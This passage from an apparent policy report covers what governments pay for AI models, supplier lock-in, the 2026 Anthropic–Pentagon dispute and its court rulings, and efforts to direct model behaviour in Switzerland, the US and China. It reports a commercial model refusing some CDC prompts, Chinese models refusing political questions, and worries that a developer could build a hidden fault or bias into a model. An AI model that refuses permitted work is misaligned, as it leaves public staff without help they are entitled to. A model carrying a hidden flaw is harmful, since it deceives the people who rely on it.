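A supplier can charge a government more once an introductory discount ends. Changing suppliers also costs money, because the agency has to move its data, rebuild the software around the model and retrain its staff. If that cost is high enough to take away the agency's bargaining power, this is called supplier lock-in. A supplier can also refuse certain uses or withdraw its product. Punishing a supplier can hurt the government too, because when one part of it cuts off a company, other parts that rely on the company may lose the service. Federal agencies in the United States ran into all of these problems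 in 2026.

### From $1 to a bill for tokens

ChatGPT cost an agency $1 a year under the first OneGov deal and now costs half the list price of its tokens. To estimate the effect on a budget, suppose each employee of the 50,000-person agency in the earlier example asks ten questions on each of 220 working days, or 110 million questions a year in total. A question with a page or two of attached text takes 2,000 tokens, and the answer takes 500. List prices differ between models and change often, so this example uses the GPT-4o prices that the public data website quoted in its NAIRR request, which were $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

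cost per question = (2,000 × $5 + 500 × $15) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0175

The year's questions would cost $1.93 million at list price. The agency pays half, $0.96 million, or about $19 per employee. That is far more than $1 but much less than the $9 million the agency would have paid if OpenAI had not waived its licence fee of $15 a month. For staff who only ask questions, the waiver saves the agency more than the token discount does.

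If 5 percent of the staff, or 2,500 people, also gave an AI agent one long job a day, such as checking a case file against the regulations, that would add $2.96 million a year to the bill. The agent rereads its material at every step, so each job takes in 2 million tokens and writes 50,000, which costs $5.38 after the discount.

| What the agency's staff do | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Anything, under the first deal | $1 |
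| Ten questions a day each, at half price | $0.96 million |
| The same, plus 2,500 agent jobs a day | $3.92 million |
| The same questions and jobs, without the discount | $7.84 million |

One employee in twenty would account for three quarters of the bill, the pattern Gartner and Forrester warned about. Suppliers often charge less for text that a model has just read, so the real figure for agents could be much lower. Even the highest figure in the table is small beside the pay of 50,000 people, which would be billions of dollars. The bigger difficulty is that a manager who budgeted $1 has to find more money mid-year or ration a tool that staff have come to rely on.

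### What it costs to leave

OpenAI's discount ends on 31 December 2028. Suppose that OpenAI then charges the full list price, while a rival offers an equally good model at half that. Moving would take each employee two hours of retraining, at $50 an hour, for a total of $5 million. Rebuilding and retesting the software connected to the model would cost another $1 million. Spread over a three-year contract, the move costs $2 million a year, and the agency should stay as long as

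old supplier's price − rival's price < cost of moving ÷ years in the new contract

If the agency's staff only ask questions, losing the discount costs it $0.96 million a year, which is less than the $2 million cost of moving, so it stays and pays double. If it also runs the agents, losing the discount costs $3.92 million a year, and it should leave. A heavy user would therefore have more bargaining power than a light one if moving cost them the same, but moving probably costs the heavy user more, because agents connect to more of an agency's systems than a chat window does.

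A rival supplier could offer to pay for the switch. The $1 deals may have worked similarly, since they covered the cost of getting officials started. Two hours of retraining may also be an overestimate, because people who can use one chatbot can mostly use another. GOV.UK Chat switched models without any obvious trouble, but an agency that has left its documents, tests and filters with its supplier would have to build its own before switching.

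### Anthropic's two limits

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, centred on the supplier's power to refuse. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling, sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for secret work, and in July 2025 gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

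Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks a target without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fighting without human control and on some kinds of surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI allows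 kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

The Pentagon argued mainly that Congress, the courts and elected leaders should set the limits on what the armed forces may do, and that a company that forbids lawful uses adds a limit no voter approved. Hegseth called this a "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, also had practical worries. He said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company for permission when they needed an exception, and he described a model as a black box whose maker could change its behaviour.

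An Anthropic executive had made this worse by asking a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. A commander could still reasonably wonder whether Claude would work in the next operation.

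On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would be treating Claude as a danger in one case and as essential in the other. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

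The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the formal determination, which barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon directly or through its contractors. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That week the Pentagon also gave its units 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

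### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's challenge to Hegseth's use of the older law and to the orders of 27 February went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the label under the older law while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. The Pentagon could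 therefore keep excluding Claude, but the wider ban remained blocked. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported both rulings.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
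| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no hearing first. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for the agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

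In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit interpreted the newer and broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" as arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product to deny its use, even if its reasons are good. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, so both rulings can stand.

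Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act did not cover Anthropic's conduct. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and she interpreted it in light of those terms. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her conclusion that the act targets "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A company that openly writes a restriction into its contract and then enforces it does not fit that description. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

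The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's systems. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It needs new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. The majority is right that this gives Anthropic power, but so does every other company that sells a closed model, including those that accept "all lawful uses", have that power. The government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers because it had announced its limits, which the Pentagon could take as a warning of future refusals but Henderson considered honest.

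Restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing some things that government users requested. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem, and that nobody there suspected bad intentions. This case matters more for public-mission AI than the military ones do, because a filter designed for the general public can hinder people whose job is to study dangerous diseases.

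The timeline partly supported each court's view on free speech. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, that the Pentagon had responded with a $200 million agreement, and that it acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in the contract terms for two years without complaint, and that officials raised the risk label only after the argument became public. Timing alone cannot settle the matter, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memo is harder for the Pentagon to explain away, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

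Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. They disagreed over whether it may also bar its contractors from using that company's product in their work for the military. The D.C. Circuit let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. Lin found nothing in the record showing which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

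Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 act stays in force until the court acts. The older label and the government-wide ban are not in force, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

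### Civilian agencies that lost Claude

Trump's order affected agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic. On the day of the order, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for offering models to other agencies. The government's personnel office also blocked access. Within about a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Commerce had removed or suspended Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security was telling staff to block it with firewalls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear filter, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI.

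An agency can switch off a chatbot in hours, but removing a model from other software takes longer. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had no list of what relied on Claude. One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had seen contracts end and "workflows thrown into disarray". Several agencies that dropped Claude run health, veterans' or financial services. A benefits assistant built on Claude could have been shut down too because of a dispute about weapons.

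Lin's injunction came four weeks after the order. The administration then let government staff and contractors use Claude again, according to *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion article in National Review. In October, GSA agreed to a new discount with Anthropic that runs until 2029. The 2018 act allowed Hegseth to exclude Claude only from the Pentagon's supply chain, so civilian agencies can now buy it.

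Contractors are in a more awkward position, because many work for both the Pentagon and civilian agencies. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Some might drop them for all clients to avoid running two versions of the same software. A civilian agency could then lose access to Claude even though no rule required it.

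The government wanted Anthropic's technology throughout the dispute. In April, while the government was defending the security-risk label in court, officials were discussing with the company how to use Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws. News reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. The government called Anthropic a security risk and then adopted its next model, so it was evidently dependent on the company.

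The punishment may also affect companies that were not involved. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Agencies need suppliers to tell them when a model is not good enough for a task, and this dispute gives suppliers a reason to say less.

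The opposite worry is that a supplier could use its position to bargain over policy. A government should not have to accept whatever conditions a company sets, and a company with no competitors could set many. But Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so it could have bought from them without applying the label.

### Several suppliers

The simplest protection is to keep more than one supplier, and federal agencies can do this cheaply because GSA's list includes several. An agency still has to test its prompts and software on the second model each time either company releases a new version. Suppose that costs $500,000 a year for the agency with 50,000 staff. Without a second supplier, a sudden ban would leave the staff with no assistant for six weeks while the agency approved a replacement.

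If the assistant saves 19 minutes a day, as the British benefits department estimated for Copilot, each employee would lose 9.5 hours over 30 working days without it. At $50 an hour, the whole agency would lose about $24 million. The second supplier is worth paying for if the chance of a sudden loss is above 2 percent a year. If the saved time is worth only a fifth as much, because people do little with it, the threshold rises to about 10 percent. A risk above either threshold seems plausible, since one of the main suppliers lost most of its federal customers within a year of signing its OneGov deal.

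A second supplier offers less protection when the suppliers have something in common. Two companies that rent the same cloud can fail together or raise their prices in the same year. If every company accepts the same government terms, an agency that wants a more cautious model will have none to choose from. If a foreign government buys from two American companies, the same president's decisions can affect both.

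### Terms that make it easier to leave

An agency can also make sure its contract lets it change suppliers. The Trump administration's April 2025 guidance on buying AI told agencies to guard against lock-in, partly by making sure they could move their data and models. The contract should let the agency export its documents, prompts, test questions and records of past answers in a common format, and should require the supplier to keep the service running for a fixed period after either side ends the contract. Anthropic offered such help voluntarily, but another company might not.

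These terms are easiest to get at the start, while suppliers are competing for the agency's business and have little reason to argue about how it might leave. In the example above, a contract that halved the $1 million cost of rebuilding software would reduce the yearly cost of moving from $2 million to about $1.83 million. The saving is modest because most of the cost was staff time, which no contract can transfer. Portability terms matter more for a public service like GOV.UK Chat, where few officials use the model directly and the test questions are the valuable part.

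Portability terms also cannot force a supplier to hand over a model it wants to keep. If a company has trained a private version of its model on an agency's records, the agency can usually take the records but not the trained parameters. A promise of continued supply did not help civilian agencies in February, because their own president told them to stop using the supplier.

### Open weights as a fallback

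An agency can keep running a downloaded open-weight model whatever its maker later decides, and if the model refuses too many requests, an agency with the right skills can retrain it.

The agency then has to pay for the chips and engineers itself. In the example, its staff ask about 17 questions a second during an eight-hour day, and perhaps 35 at busy times. If one chip can answer one question a second, the agency needs 35 chips, which cost $700,000 a year at the San Diego price of about $20,000 each. Five engineers at $200,000 bring the total to $1.7 million, compared with $0.96 million for ChatGPT. If ten agencies shared the engineers, each could pay about $800,000, slightly less than for ChatGPT. The chip speed is a rough assumption, and a larger model would need more chips.

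An agency that wants only a fallback can spend much less. It can download a model, test it once or twice a year on its own questions, and arrange in advance to rent chips if it needs them. The copy will become outdated and will probably give worse answers than the best commercial model. That may be acceptable for answering childcare questions for a few months, but less so for an AI agent that handles case files.

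Choosing a model is a political problem because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of them a security risk. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that they want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models instead. They also warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years, so users can become locked in even to a free model.

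Running a Chinese model on an agency's own disconnected servers removes part of the security risk, since the model cannot send anything to China. But the developer could still have deliberately built in a fault or bias, and tests may miss one that appears only in rare conditions. Michael raised the same worry about Claude. The worry is more serious for Chinese models because their developers answer to a government that the United States regards as an adversary, and both supply chain laws plainly cover that kind of threat. Published training data would make it easier to test for such flaws, but most open-weight models come without it.

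The chairs' proposal is not law, and American agencies would have alternatives if it passed, such as Ai2's OLMo and Google's Gemma 4, which beat Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5 in the Apertus team's tests. But a ban would be harder on agencies that need larger models, because no American model they can download matches the largest Chinese ones. A contractor that had already built a benefits assistant on Qwen would have to rebuild and retest it.

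Other governments can weigh the risks differently. Kenya's agriculture ministry has little bargaining power with American or Chinese suppliers, and a downloaded copy of an open model gives it some protection from both. Its farm advisers could ask a Chinese and an American open model the same bean-planting questions and compare the answers before relying on either.

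## Does public direction change what a model is trained to do?

A government that contracts with a second supplier or downloads a backup model is still choosing among models that other people trained. Those people decided when the model refuses a request, how it answers questions about immigration and what it does when evidence is weak. Developers call this work alignment, meaning training and instructing a model to behave as intended, but the term doesn't specify whose intentions count.

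A weather centre can write its priorities into a training formula, for example by giving cropland more weight. Political and moral priorities are harder to write down, and governments have tried several approaches. A Swiss public team trained its model on a list of principles, the United States has put its priorities into purchasing contracts, and China has passed a rule that covers every public chatbot. Governments also pay for safety research that any developer can use.

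### The Swiss AI Charter

The team that built Apertus, the Swiss public language model, wrote the Swiss AI Charter in August 2025. It has 11 articles divided into 68 short clauses. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they drew it from Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and respect for several languages and cultures. Most of it, such as the call for accurate answers, would suit any country. The most distinctively Swiss article, on collective decisions, instructs the model to prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, defer to local decisions and encourage "steady, careful steps". The last instruction favours people who want gradual change over those who want a quick break with the past, so it is not neutral.

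To find out whether the public agreed, the team recruited Swiss residents through Prolific, a paid survey website, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Participants read each article in full, in random order, and answered "to what extent should AI chatbots follow this principle?" The table gives the answers in percent.

| Article | What the AI should do | Always | Usually | Unsure | Usually or always not |
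|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | Give clear, accurate and useful answers | 75.2 | 17.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | Use verified facts and admit uncertainty | 87.1 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 3. Respectful communication | Be courteous across cultures | 70.3 | 21.1 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 4. Preventing harm | Put safety first and refuse harmful requests | 91.3 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
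| 5. Value conflicts | Explain trade-offs openly | 67.6 | 24.9 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 6. Professional limits | Inform, but not act as a doctor or lawyer | 61.8 | 26.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 7. Collective decisions | Support consensus and fair debate | 61.0 | 26.5 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 8. Autonomy | Respect choices and privacy | 72.6 | 18.1 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 9. Long-term thinking | Weigh effects on later generations | 59.5 | 26.5 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
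| 10. Human agency | Leave control with people | 70.2 | 21.1 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 11. AI identity | Be honest about being an AI | 66.1 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 3.3 |

The team reports that 71.8 percent of answers were "always" and that 97.3 percent of people with an opinion agreed. The figures in the rows are slightly lower, at 71.2 and about 96.9 percent, possibly because the rows include people who failed an attention check. The team gives the sample as 163 and says that about 88 percent of respondents passed the check. That would mean about 185 people responded. The smallest share in the rows, 0.5 percent, fits one person in 185 but is too small for one person in 163.

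Support was very high however it was counted, but this is weak evidence that the public chose the Charter's values. The article with the most Swiss content got one of the lowest shares of "always". People who join paid surveys or university experiments also differ from the general population, and they could only react to a text that researchers had already written. The team plans to open the Charter to revision by other institutions and the public, which would be a better reason to call its values publicly chosen.

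The larger weakness is that people approved the principles one at a time. Suppose a user asks how to fast for ten days. Under Article 8, the model should respect the user's choice and avoid paternalism, but under Article 4 it should put safety first. More than 90 percent of respondents supported each article, but their answers do not show which one they would put first, or how much more weight they would give it.

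A second task, in which people ranked the 11 principles by importance, came closer to this problem. They put knowledge and reasoning well ahead of the rest, with preventing harm and human agency also high. Collective decisions, long-term thinking and value conflicts came lower. But a ranking doesn't show how much of one principle people would give up for another, and the team did not include the ranking in the instructions for the model that scored Apertus's answers.

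### Turning principles into scores

The team applied the Charter mainly to contested questions. It used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to sort a published set of prompts into those with a correct answer and those where the answer depends on a person's ideology. The team then added prompts from two other collections to the second group, bringing it to 72,698 of about 453,000 prompts, or 16 percent. The two groups are hard to tell apart. On 800 prompts labelled by volunteers from the two universities, Qwen's labels matched theirs 73 percent of the time, and any two volunteers agreed only 66 percent of the time.

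For the other 84 percent, the team used a scoring model that other developers had trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. So this stage of Apertus's training mostly followed ordinary ideas of a good answer, not the Charter.

For each contested prompt, several Llama and Qwen models wrote replies, and Apertus wrote ten of its own. Qwen3-32B then read the full Charter, the question and one reply at a time, and rated each reply from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. The team scored each reply by averaging the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Qwen3-32B gave to each. For example, a 20 percent chance of 6, 50 percent of 7 and 30 percent of 8 gave a score of 7.1. Qwen3-32B then compared the five best replies in pairs to rank them.

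Training used the replies' ranks. Let R be the share of Apertus's own ten replies that scored no higher than the reply in question. The training method, called QRPO, pushes the model towards this target:

new probability of the reply ÷ old probability = e^(R/β) ÷ Z, where Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and the team used an average value of about 0.03. At that value, a reply that scored at least as well as all ten (R = 1) should become 33 times as likely as before, one with R = 0.9 only 1.2 times as likely, and one with R = 0.8 about a twenty-fourth as likely. The team trained in small steps, so Apertus would have moved only part of the way toward these probabilities. But the method mainly rewards the top tenth of replies, so the judge's slight preference between two good answers can decide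 which one the model learns.

How the judge interprets the Charter therefore matters a great deal. To test the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B rewrite good replies into successively and obviously worse versions, then checked whether its scores fell with each one. This shows that Qwen can score bad answers lower, but not that it applies neutrality as a Swiss voter would to questions about Taiwan or membership of the European Union. Alibaba develops its models under Chinese rules on political content, and giving Qwen the Charter may or may not have outweighed what it learned under those rules. A simple check would be to have judges from several countries score the same replies and count how often the top one changes.

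The Charter had less influence elsewhere in training. In an earlier stage, which taught Apertus to follow instructions, 226 of about 4.2 million examples came from the Charter. The team also includes a summary of the Charter in the instructions it recommends for chatbots, but anyone who runs the model can delete those instructions.

The team measured the effect of its legal rules more directly than the effect of the Charter. It trained the small Apertus on a collection of example conversations, with and without the conversations whose licences restrict reuse. Removing those conversations lowered the average score on 13 tests from 0.443 to 0.417 and halved the score on a strict version of the MMLU knowledge test. It raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 0.486 to 0.518. Public direction changed the model here, mostly by making it less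 capable.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States government buys its language models, so it has tried to direct them through contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "unbiased AI principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

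The White House budget office, OMB, turned these principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to every language model that a federal agency buys, except in national security systems. The agency must ask the supplier for its usage policy, a summary of how it built and tested the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. If the supplier refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract.

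For riskier uses, such as a chatbot for the public, the agency may also request the supplier's hidden instructions to the model, the topics that its filters block and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It can also ask for results from paired prompts. For example, a tester might request one speech in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then compare how often the model refuses and how strong the arguments are. This test is sensible, but it works only for questions with two comparable sides.

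The memorandum does not prescribe how a company should train its model, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Free open-source models are exempt from the contract terms, though agencies are supposed to check them before use. An agency that trains its own model is expected to document the same things a supplier would. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

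Agencies have had trouble applying the principles to research. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave the department's contracting officers a clause to insert when they buy AI. It excluded, for now, the contracts under which universities and companies run the national laboratories, because the department has not worked out which scientific models the principles should cover. Some scientific models, such as those that predict how a plasma behaves, have no obvious ideological content.

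### GSA's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates the government's shared contracts, went further in a draft published on 6 March 2026, a week after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's policies. These terms were close to those Anthropic had rejected at the Pentagon, and GSA proposed them for civilian agencies too.

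The draft would not have required a supplier to retrain its model. A model can refuse because its maker trained it to, or because a separate filter blocks the question or the answer. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) concludes that GSA was targeting refusals caused by filters, but warns that the practical difference "may be thin". A model could still refuse after its supplier switched off the filter.

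The argument for such a term is that the public, through its elected government, should decide what public employees may ask. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that the problem is not limited to the military. But the supplier's filters also protect the agency. An agency that had to replace them for a public chatbot would need people to write and test its own filters, as the British team did for GOV.UK Chat.

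GSA dropped both terms in a revised draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new licence covered only the contract's purposes and the features the company sells commercially. But the neutrality rules became stricter, requiring suppliers to "ensure" that a model followed the two principles, where the March draft had asked only for "commercial efforts". The new draft also listed the ways a supplier might introduce ideology, including its choice of training data.

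GSA received more than 75 comments on its AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Nvidia objected that a company that publishes an open-weight model can't promise to meet the terms, because it may never see any government data or even know that a contractor uses its model. An industry coalition said that contractors in general cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

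GSA announced the final clause on 28 September, with much weaker wording.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles; names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma | Must "ensure" compliance; no longer names that example | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective |
| Power to suspend the AI | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
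| Supplier's share of the cost of removing the AI after a breach | Reasonable costs | Up to a cap set for each contract | Up to 25 percent of the order |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause as a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its own regulations before it completes a formal rule. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it.

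The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", using standards it chooses itself. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" wording with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more worried because people disagree about what counts as ideological. For example, a health assistant might accurately tell a pregnant patient that Black women in the United States die in childbirth at a much higher rate than white women, and an official looking for ideology might mark it down. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the vague wording to pressure a supplier, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

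The clause covers how a contractor will "design, train, and configure" a model, but it is unlikely to change training much. Every supplier already says that its models are accurate and objective. Suppliers also sell the same model to millions of other customers, so if an agency complained, the cheapest response would be to add a few sentences to the model's instructions for government users. Suppliers may still adjust their models in advance to avoid trouble, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. It might help that a supplier has to tell the government within seven days about a change that makes a model materially more biased, less safe or less truthful.

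### China's rule and its effect

China regulates the companies that offer AI models, whether or not the government is the customer. Since August 2023, its interim measures have required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could incite people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard sets tests for these requirements. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Their models must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list they should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of those on a list they should answer. Companies must also sample their training data and drop a source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful.

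For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and from American companies 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did reply.

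The rule may not have caused the whole gap. Chinese websites were censored long before 2023, so a model trained on them would have less to say about some events even without the rule. But the Chinese models also held back more when the questions were in English, where that explanation is weaker. A filter outside the model can't explain everything either, because people who ran DeepSeek's weights on their own computers still got refusals. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to remove them.

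China's rule is therefore the strongest evidence that a government can change what models do. It works because it applies to every service offered to the public, has numerical tests, and lets the regulator keep a product off the market. The American clause has tests but no published pass mark, and a supplier that dislikes it can sell to someone else. The Swiss Charter was used directly in training, but it binds only one team. China's example also shows that public direction can be effective without serving the public, since people who ask about their own government get worse answers.

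A government with some engineers can retrain an open model the way Perplexity did, and so change part of the behaviour of a model that another state has directed. The model will keep its original bias on topics that nobody thinks to test.

### Public money for safety research

A government can also pay people to find out how models go wrong, then leave it to developers to use the results. The best-known public body doing this is Britain's AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers and tests companies' models, sometimes before release. Its annual budget was about £66 million in 2025. That is large for a government laboratory, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, one of the companies it tests, spent nearly 80 times as much on compute that year.

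The institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which started with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. A company that helps fund research on its own products might influence which questions the researchers ask, but OpenAI's one-fifth share is not enough to control the programme.

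In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a two-year, $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems from 2023, which a charity, Open Philanthropy, helped pay for. Even if all the money had been public, $10 million a year would be about 1.5 percent of the $655 million the foundation now plans to spend annually on AI. The true share for safety is higher, because other grants also cover reliability, privacy and security. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted published papers and found that about 2 percent of AI research between 2017 and 2022 dealt with safety.

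Nobody can reliably say what share of public compute goes to safety research. Several of the first projects in NAIRR, the American programme that shares computing power with researchers, studied the safety and privacy of language models, but the programme's published totals do not separate safety from other subjects. A funder could ask applicants to mark safety projects on the form, then report the chip-hours those projects received.

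This spending is small, but it has changed commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed security weaknesses that British government researchers found, and Anthropic built a nuclear filter with American government experts. In both cases the companies had a reason to act because the flaws could have embarrassed them. Public research will probably have less effect where a fix would drive away customers.

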